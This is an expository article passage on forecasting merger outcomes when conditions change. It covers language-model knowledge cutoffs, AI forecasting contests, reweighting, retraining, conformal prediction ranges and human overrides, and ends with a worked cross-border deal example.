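To prevent hindsight, the researchers used only models whose training text ended before the test began. This makes the results more trustworthy, but it also means they come from older models. A newer model might read the notes better, but testing it properly requires deals announced after its training ended, and those take months to resolve.

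### When a language model's knowledge goes out of date

Language models have little information about events after their knowledge cutoff, the date their training text ends. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, measured how the models' accuracy changes over time. They used language models to generate roughly 31,500 forecasting questions from news articles published between January 2020 and December 2024. Each question was about something the article reported, worded as if it had not happened yet. They put the questions to eight other models or versions, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

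Average accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 64.7% at the start of the period to 50.7% at the end, close to guessing. On multiple-choice questions, where guessing would average 25%, it fell from 58.3% to 51.7%. GPT-4's accuracy on multiple-choice questions declined by about 4% a year before its cutoff of April 2023 and by almost 19% a year afterwards.

Questions from before the cutoff test what the model remembers, so some drop in accuracy at the cutoff is inevitable and doesn't mean that the model has become worse at forecasting. Five of the models have a known cutoff, and each was tested on two types of question. Accuracy fell faster after the cutoff in only six of those ten comparisons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was falling even before its cutoff of April 2024, from 81% on yes-or-no questions from 2020 to 74% on those from 2023. Dai and colleagues suggest that this is because training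 data contain less text about recent years. They also counted refusals to answer as wrong, which pushed two of the models below 50%.

Their tests with extra information are more relevant to deals, because a merger system always gets current documents. Giving a model recent news articles usually improved its accuracy, but accuracy still declined over time. One model did worse with articles from before its cutoff than with no articles, much as the lapsed bid from 2019 misled the merger system. When models received the article that contained the answer, accuracy rose to around 90%, but most models still did worse on later questions.

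Dai and colleagues conclude that outdated training makes it harder for a model to interpret even the right document. That is plausible, but the later questions may also have been harder. In late 2024, the researchers switched to different models for writing the questions. They also didn't compare the old models with one trained on the later text, a comparison Iovine and colleagues made with other data. The models whose performance declined are also now old. The result is still a reason for caution in forecasting mergers. The notes given to a model can include a regulator's new investigation, but the model's prediction of what usually happens next may reflect an earlier period.

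### Models trained on many tables

Tabular foundation models are another attempt to reduce the need for deal records. They are neural networks trained on a very large number of other tables, which for the best-known models are mostly artificial. To forecast a merger, a user gives the network a table of past deals and their outcomes, plus a row for the new deal, and it returns a prediction without changing its weights. Because the network has already learned how features and outcomes tend to be related in tables generally, it may need fewer deals to find a pattern. But it doesn't read documents, and it learns about mergers only from the rows it receives.

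*Beyond IID* (2026) compares three of these models with eight conventional ones, including XGBoost, on 142 datasets. It matches the type of test to each dataset, using random splits for some, out-of-time tests for others, and holding out whole groups, such as a hospital or a country, for the rest. A tabular foundation model was significantly better than every conventional model on half of the datasets, and one matched the best conventional model on another 20%. The conventional models clearly won on the remaining 42 datasets.

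Training sets of more than 100,000 rows and tests on held-out groups explained where the new models did badly. Size also explained most of their apparent weakness in out-of-time tests, because 57% of the datasets with such tests had more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the others.

Merger records are small enough for these models to do well. Someone with 1,244 deals who wants to forecast next year's probably has good reason to try one. An investor entering a country with no past deals has less reason to, because the country is a held-out group. The evidence on groups is somewhat uncertain, though, because the researchers prepared grouped data in a way that put one of the three models at a disadvantage. They also tuned the conventional models but not the new ones. Several of the researchers helped develop the tabular foundation models, and four work with a company that builds them,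 so independent tests of the favourable results would be useful.

The main results are also rankings, so the best model in an out-of-time test may still be much less accurate on later cases than on earlier ones. If a regulator changes its policy and the new deals look the same as the old ones, a tabular foundation model has no more information about the change than XGBoost does.

### Forecasting contests with unknown outcomes

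Live contests give the clearest evidence on how well language models predict new events, because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that many papers that claim AI systems match the best human forecasters rely on past questions and report problems with leaked information.

The forecasting website Metaculus runs contests between AI systems and a team of ten professional forecasters. It combines the forecasts of the ten best AI systems and compares them with the professionals' forecasts on the same questions. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

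| Contest | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The AI systems have improved a lot since mid-2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' lead in the summer contest was far too small to be statistically significant. This doesn't prove that the teams are equally good. The spring contest had only 99 shared questions, and its result was consistent with anything from a lead of about five points for the professionals to a lead of about two for the AI systems. Individual professionals also did better than the team scores suggest. Nine of the ten beat every AI system in the spring, and four did so in the summer.

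In another contest, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, though the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. One developer built the winning system in less than 150 hours.

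The third main source is ForecastBench, a continuously updated set of forecasting questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute acknowledges the problem with the comparison and planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn.

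The evidence is less encouraging on whether an AI system can beat the market price, which is what a trader needs to know. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the forecasters receive the current price. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 forecasters, nearly all of those with enough settled questions to test, did worse than they would have by copying the price. None did better by a statistically convincing margin. Because the analysis corrected for having tested 527 forecasters, it could easily have missed a small advantage.

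This seems to conflict with the merger study, where the fine-tuned model beat the market. Scoring may explain part of the difference, because class-balanced scoring penalises prices that correctly reflect a low failure rate. A share price is also a less direct forecast than a prediction-market price, since turning it into a probability requires a guess at the collapse value. And the merger system specialises in one kind of event, for which it has a large collection of documents. Jajal and colleagues mention an earlier system, AIA Forecaster, that did worse than prediction-market prices on its own but beat them when the two were combined, so a language model can add information even when the price is the better forecast.

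Hindustan Times reports that a developer turned 35 dollars into 1.94 million in seven months on the betting site Kalshi. That was the sixth-best return in the site's history, one of the luckiest or most skilful results among a great many attempts, so it is weak evidence of what a typical user could expect.

The forecasting contests cover politics, economics, sport and many other subjects, so a good average score doesn't guarantee good forecasts of mergers. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that both AI systems and the best human forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI itself. One explanation is that they start from a historical base rate and adjust it only slightly, which works well until conditions change quickly. Another is that questions about AI progress all depend on the same trend, so a single mistake about that trend made many forecasts wrong.

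Buyers and companies also ask conditional questions, such as whether a higher offer would make a deal more likely to close. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a test about a year earlier. Researchers were still working on a newer measurement in November 2026. Even a good answer to such a question might only reflect a correlation, as with the leading advisers who took easier deals. The contests also settle within months, so they can't show how well an AI system would predict a startup's success eight years ahead.

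## What can be done before relying on a prediction

A modeller can correct for some differences between old deals and new ones. Each correction works only if something else about the deals has stayed the same, so someone still has to judge whether it has.

### Reweighting past deals

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 past deals were domestic and 100 were cross-border, and that half of the deals in an investor's pipeline are cross-border. Reweighting gives each past deal a weight equal to the new share of its type divided by the old share:

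$$w_{\text{domestic}} = \frac{0.5}{0.9} \approx 0.56 \qquad w_{\text{cross-border}} = \frac{0.5}{0.1} = 5$$

The training program multiplies each deal's loss by its weight, so the 100 cross-border deals together count as much as the 900 domestic ones. If 88% of the domestic deals and 70% of the cross-border deals closed, the closing rate in the records is 86% and the weighted rate is 79%. The weighted rate is right for the pipeline if each type still closes as often as before.

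A model that ignores whether a deal is cross-border would predict 86% for every deal if trained without the weights and 79% if trained with them. A model that uses this feature would predict 88% for one type of deal and 70% for the other, with or without the weights. Reweighted training therefore helps mainly when a model is too simple to fit both types well. Reweighting is more widely useful in testing, because weighting the errors on held-out deals gives an estimate of the average error on the new mix of deals.

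The price is a less precise estimate. A common rule of thumb, which Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, also use, gives the number of equally weighted deals that would be about as informative:

$$\hat{n} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{900 \times 0.56^2 + 100 \times 5^2} \approx 360$$

Formal guarantees can discount the data more heavily. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which a rare group has a weight of about 21. Any guarantee that scales with the largest weight is then only as strong as it would be with about 1/21 of the data. With a largest weight of 5, the 1,000 deals would count as 200.

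When deals differ in many features, nobody can count the share of every combination. Tibshirani and colleagues instead train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If it gives a case a probability $p$ of being new, the case's weight is proportional to $p/(1-p)$. In their experiment, one type of classifier gave about 2% of cases a probability of 1, which made their weights infinite. The researchers solved this by keeping every probability between 0.01 and 0.99.

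No such fix can supply deals that the records lack. If no past buyer was state-owned, the records contain no deals with state-owned buyers to weight. Reweighting can't repair concept shift either. Suppose a new law on foreign investment cuts the closing rate of cross-border deals from 70% to 50%. The weighted records still contain the old outcomes, so they still give a closing rate of 79% for the pipeline, although the true rate is now 69%.

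Reweighting can even do harm if the way deals are recorded has changed but the deals themselves have not. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) show this in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, using a model that predicts which customers will leave a music-streaming service. They wanted to estimate the model's current F1 score, which combines precision and recall, before the outcomes were known. When they simulated customers actually listening less, reweighting cut the average error of the estimate from 0.12 to 0.01. When they simulated a database fault that set the recorded listening of half the customers to zero, reweighting raised the error from 0.09 to 0.16, because it treated active customers as if they had stopped listening. A deal database that stops recording termination fees could cause the same mistake.

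### Retraining on recent deals

The direct remedy for concept shift is to retrain the model on deals made after the change. But there are few recent deals, and adding older ones to get more data also brings back the old pattern.

Suppose that 20 deals of some kind occur each year, that about 40% of them close, and that the true closing rate falls by two percentage points a year. A modeller forecasts next year's rate with the average of the last $k$ years. Those years are on average $(k+1)/2$ years older than the year to be forecast, so the forecast is too high by $k+1$ points. The expected squared error, in squared percentage points, is roughly

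$$(k+1)^2 + \frac{120}{k}$$

where the second term is the effect of luck in a small sample.

| Years of data | Too high by | Standard error | Typical total error | Typical total error if outcomes take eight years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 points | 11.0 points | 11.1 points | 21.1 points |
| 4 | 5 points | 5.5 points | 7.4 points | 21.7 points |
| 10 | 11 points | 3.5 points | 11.5 points | 27.2 points |

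Four years is the best choice here, and ten is about as bad as one. The last column shows the typical error when outcomes take eight years to become known, as with some startup labels. The newest usable deals are then eight years older, and the typical error is at least 20 points for every $k$.

Large mergers usually close or fail within a year, so the delay in learning their outcomes is less serious. But the newest outcomes come mostly from quick deals, and a modeller who retrains on them immediately will underweight deals that go through long regulatory reviews. It is safer to wait until nearly all the deals announced in a given month have closed or failed, and then add the whole month.

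A modeller can also retrain only part of the model. After a pure label shift, for example, a logistic regression needs only a new intercept, which can be set using the recent closing rate. If 70 of 100 recent deals closed, the estimated rate has a standard error of about five percentage points. The same 100 deals might include only 15 hostile bids, too few to estimate a new weight for hostility.

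Iovine and colleagues propose measuring how long a model lasts by its stability horizon, the longest time for which it keeps a chosen fraction of the accuracy that a newly trained model would have. On satellite photographs, a model updated yearly lasted 5.1 years on average after its last update, but they required it to keep only 60% of the achievable accuracy and could follow it for six years at most. An investor who compares forecasts with a break-even figure of 94.5% would need a much stricter standard and should expect a shorter horizon. Measuring the horizon also requires later outcomes, so a past horizon can guide a retraining schedule only if the pace of change stays roughly the same.

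### Recognising unfamiliar deals

Because a model gives a probability even for a deal unlike any in its records, a modeller needs a separate check for unfamiliar deals. A simple one is the distance to the nearest precedent. If $x_j$ is the new deal's value of feature $j$, $x'_j$ is the past deal's value and $s_j$ is the feature's standard deviation, the distance is

$$d(x,x') = \sqrt{\sum_j \left(\frac{x_j - x'_j}{s_j}\right)^2}$$

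Suppose that the standard deviation is 4 billion dollars for deal values and 15 percentage points for premiums. A new bid is worth 9 billion at a premium of 60%, and the nearest past bid was worth 8 billion at a premium of 45%. The distance between them, in standard deviations, is $\sqrt{0.25^2 + 1^2}$, or about 1.03. If 95% of past deals were within 0.6 of another past deal, the new bid is unusual, even if many past bids were worth 9 billion and many others had a premium of 60%.

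The result depends on which features are chosen. Adding ten irrelevant ones could make an ordinary deal look far from the training data, and leaving out an important one could hide what makes a deal unusual.

Another check is to train several models of different types and compare their predictions. For the $80 billion deal discussed earlier, three reasonable models predicted closing probabilities of 77%, 14% and 68%. That spread is a clear warning, but it wouldn't appear among models of the same type. Ten sets of boosted trees, each trained on a different sample of the records, would all give predictions that stop changing with deal size beyond the largest past deal, so they could agree closely on about 77% and all be wrong.

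A model can still mispredict a deal that resembles the ones it was trained on. Distance and disagreement both depend on the recorded features, so neither would reveal a founder who will never sell or an unannounced change in a regulator's policy.

A warning can also flag a change that does little harm. Leest and colleagues cite earlier findings that changes in features are only weakly related to actual losses of accuracy. In their own streaming example, which combined real data with simulated faults, many customers' profiles were missing in the sixth week, but restoring them would have helped the model little. In the eighth week, when the share of customers leaving nearly doubled from the week before, the model's performance fell sharply and their estimate missed the fall. An investor who gets a warning should therefore examine the deal, but should take only weak reassurance from not getting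 one.

### Turning past errors into a range

Conformal prediction puts a range around a numerical forecast, such as the number of days until a deal closes. For a yes-or-no outcome it produces a list of the outcomes that remain plausible, and for a risky deal that list will often contain both, which doesn't help a trader who needs a probability. For a 90% range, the most common version works as follows:

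1. Train the model on some of the past deals.
2. Use it to predict the remaining $n$ deals, called the calibration set, and record the size of each error.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position $0.9(n+1)$, rounded up.
4. Subtract that error from the new forecast, and add it, to get the two ends of the range.

With 99 calibration deals, all of which closed, the position is 90. If the 90th error is 60 days and the model predicts that a new deal will take 180 days, the range is 120 to 240 days. With only eight calibration deals, the position would be 9. There is no ninth error, so the method could give only an unlimited range.

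The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old deals and the new one is equally likely. The new deal's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 90. This holds even if the model is poor, though the range will then be wide. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are always exchangeable, but deals from before and after a change in the market are not.

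Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only to the average over all deals. Suppose the range contains the true duration for 94% of domestic deals but only 54% of cross-border ones. If 90% of the deals are domestic, the average is 90%. In the pipeline that is half cross-border, it falls to 74%.

In *Uncertainty quantification in automated valuation models with spatially weighted conformal prediction*, Hjort, Hermansen and colleagues (2023) found this kind of unevenness in 26,362 sales of flats in Oslo. Standard conformal ranges were too wide in some parts of the city and too narrow in others. Giving more weight to errors from nearby sales made the coverage more even. They also point out that valuation models usually lack data on a flat's floor plan and interior quality, so two flats with the same range may carry quite different risks.

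If only the mix of features has changed, weighting the old cases can restore the guarantee. Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. Ranges with a 90% target covered 90.2% of ordinary test cases, but only 82.2% after the researchers deliberately changed the mix. Coverage rose to 90.8% with the correct weights and 91.0% with estimated weights, though it varied more from trial to trial because weighting reduced the effective sample size. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a similar correction for label shift. The correction for a changed mix requires that outcomes still depend on the features as before and that new cases fall within the range of the old ones (*KMM-CP*, 2026).

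Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, derived a limit on the damage when exchangeability fails in an unknown way. The modeller chooses a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 for each past deal in advance, for example giving recent deals more weight. Let $d_i$ measure how far swapping past deal $i$ with the new one would change the distribution of the data, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete one. Then

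$$\text{lost coverage} \le \frac{\sum_i w_i d_i}{1 + \sum_i w_i}$$

The $d_i$ are unknown in practice, but the formula shows why it makes sense to give little weight to deals from very different conditions. Barber and colleagues compared three versions of the method on real data, with a target of 90%.

| Data | Ordinary ranges | Weighted ranges | Weighted ranges and weighted training |
|---|---|---|---|
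| Electricity transfers between two Australian states | 85.2% | 89.0% | 89.3% |
| Change in Democratic votes by US county, 2016 to 2020 | 74.3% | 82.0% | 84.0% |

For the electricity data, the researchers gave more weight to recent observations. For the election, they trained on counties in the Eastern time zone, predicted the rest of the country, and gave more weight to counties with similar populations. The election case is more like an investor entering a new country, and even the best of the three versions missed its target by six points in that case.

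After a sudden change, the guarantee recovers slowly. If each deal gets 1% less weight than the next one, the lost coverage is at most $0.99^k$ once $k$ independent deals have followed the change. This upper limit is 37 percentage points after 100 deals and 5 points after 300, though the actual loss may be much smaller. At 100 mergers between competitors a year, 300 deals would take three years. Barber and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for a new deal from a distribution that bears no resemblance to the old one.

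### Training and testing for change

Other methods try to make the model itself less sensitive to change, but early results were discouraging. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released DomainBed, a set of image-recognition tests that evaluate each model in a setting it was not trained on. Carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as the specialised methods. WILDS, released in 2021, tests models on shifts that occur in practice, such as medical images from new hospitals, and the later Wild-Time arranges data by date. According to Iovine and colleagues, even large models lost substantial accuracy on later data in these benchmarks.

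Newer work on tabular data has produced small gains. *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (Cai and Ye, 2025) addresses the problem that a number's meaning can change over time. A salary that was high twenty years ago may be average now, and the same goes for a billion-dollar deal. The method shifts, stretches and reshapes each feature according to the date, so that a value counts as high or low relative to its time. Cai and Ye tested it on eight datasets in which the test cases come later than the training cases.

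A neural network with this adjustment had the best average rank among 20 methods (3.50), ahead of CatBoost (4.375), a program for gradient-boosted trees. The adjustment improved a simpler network by 2.09% on average, but that network still ranked well behind the boosted trees.

The average rank overstates the adjusted network's advantage over CatBoost. The network beat CatBoost on five datasets by between 0.02% and 1.2%, tied on one, and lost on the other two by 1.0% and 1.9%. This evidence gives an investor who already uses boosted trees little reason to switch. A modeller can easily try the underlying idea by adding each deal's size rank among that year's deals as a feature. The dollar value should stay in the data too, because some legal thresholds depend on it.

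Leest and colleagues test a model by reweighting old cases to match the mix of new ones. They also reproduce known recording faults in the old data, run the model on the damaged records, and compare its predictions with the known outcomes. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, of three ways to estimate a model's current accuracy when some data are missing.

| Task | Assume that accuracy has not changed | Reweighting alone | Reweighting and reproducing the fault |
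|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve tasks from the TableShift collection | 3.38 | 2.55 | 1.70 |
| Customers leaving a streaming service | 13.45 | 4.87 | 2.95 |
| Loan defaults | 6.71 | 1.80 | 1.46 |

The researchers created the faults themselves and told the method which ones had occurred, so results in practice would probably be worse. The advantage also depends on the measure. For the F1 score on loan defaults, assuming no change gave the smallest error of the three methods. Still, the approach would be easy to apply to deals. If a database stops recording termination fees, a modeller can delete that field from old records and measure how much accuracy the model loses.

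### When people overrule the model

People can check for facts that the data don't contain. Missing or outdated facts were the main cause of the largest errors in the merger study. A lawyer who reads the agreement may find a clause that was missing from the model's data, and may also know about a rule change before any deal under the new rule has closed or failed.

Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Due Diligence Applications Need Rigorous Human Oversight* (2026) lists other things that AI tools may miss when they review a company's documents, including repeated lawsuits, differences between jurisdictions and the competitive importance of a non-compete clause. The article is an opinion piece by two lawyers, who have an interest in advising companies to employ more lawyers, and it contains no data on how often people catch what the software misses. But the examples are plausible because each depends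 on context that a standard record leaves out.

The seller's motive deserves a separate check because of the winner's curse. The buyer can ask why the owner wants to sell now, whether other buyers have looked at the company and withdrawn, and what the owner knows that the accounts don't yet show. If the seller accepts an offer quickly, that is a reason to recheck the valuation.

Evidence is mixed on whether people with extra knowledge improve a forecast by overriding it. In 2009, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues published a study of more than 60,000 sales forecasts at four supply-chain companies, where staff could adjust a computer's forecast. On average, the adjustments improved accuracy at three of the four companies. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones often made forecasts worse. One explanation is that people make large changes when they have specific news and small ones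 when they only have a feeling. Upward adjustments were also much less likely to help than downward ones.

The results were less favourable in hiring. Hoffman, Kahn and Li reported in 2018 that managers who overruled a job test's recommendations more often ended up with worse hires on average, measured by how long the workers stayed. Neither study covers acquisitions. Deal teams may have more specific information than a hiring manager, but they may also want the deal to go ahead.

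A team can use the Brier score to check whether overriding the model improves its forecasts. Cutting a forecast from 85% to 60%, for example, improves the expected score if the true chance is below the midpoint, 72.5%. Nobody can observe the true chance for a single deal, but over many overrides the team can compare average scores to see whether people or the model did better. This requires writing down both forecasts, and the reason for the change, before the outcome is known, because people tend to remember the overrides that worked.

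### One cross-border deal

Suppose a foreign manufacturer offers 50 dollars a share in cash for a listed company that makes industrial sensors. The shares trade at 47 dollars, and an investor expects them to fall to 35 if the deal collapses. An investor who buys at 47 gains 3 dollars a share if the deal closes and loses 12 if it doesn't, so the probability of closing must be above 80% for the purchase to profit on average. A logistic regression trained on the 1,000 past deals forecasts 86%, which implies an average gain of 90 cents a share before interest.

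Nine-tenths of the deals in the training data were domestic, and the model gives cash payment the same weight in domestic and foreign deals. When the modeller retrains it, counting each domestic deal 0.56 times and each foreign deal 5 times so that the two groups have about equal influence, the forecast drops to 83% and the average gain falls to 45 cents.

The deal does not look unusual. It is as similar to its nearest precedents as most past deals are to theirs, and three other types of model give forecasts between 81% and 85%. Of the 20 most similar cross-border deals, 16 (80%) closed, with a standard error of nine percentage points. The precedents are therefore consistent with the forecast but can't show that the true chance is above the break-even figure.

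The investor also wants to know how long the money might be tied up. The model predicts 180 days if the deal closes. The ordinary 90% range is 120 to 240 days, but it is based mostly on domestic deals. A range based on the model's errors on 40 completed cross-border deals is wider, from 70 to 290 days. The merger agreement lets either company withdraw after 270 days, so the investor asks a lawyer whether the companies can extend that deadline. The lawyer confirms that they can, and the forecast probability of closing stays at 83%.

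While checking the agreement, the lawyer discovers that a security review for foreign buyers of sensor makers became compulsory last month. No deal in the records went through it. If the review blocks a share $r$ of the deals that would otherwise have closed, the chance of closing is

$$0.83 \times (1 - r)$$

The chance stays above 80% only if $r$ is below 3.6%. If the review blocked one deal in five, the chance would be 66%, and buying at 47 dollars would lose about 2 dollars a share on average.

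The investor could adjust the forecast for a problem whose effect on past deals is known. For example, if a large shareholder opposed the bid, and such opposition had been four times as common in failed deals as in completed ones, the forecast would fall from 83% to about 55%. No such ratio exists for the new review. Retraining would require outcomes that don't exist yet, and reweighting can't help because no past deal went through the review. So the investor sets the prediction aside and doesn't buy at 47 dollars.

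At a lower price the forecast would be useful again. If the shares fell to 41 dollars and the collapse value was still 35, the investor would need only a 40% chance of closing to break even. Buying would be profitable on average unless the review blocked more than about half of the deals that would otherwise have closed. The lawyer may be able to rule out a rate that high, even if nobody can say whether the true rate is 2% or 20%.
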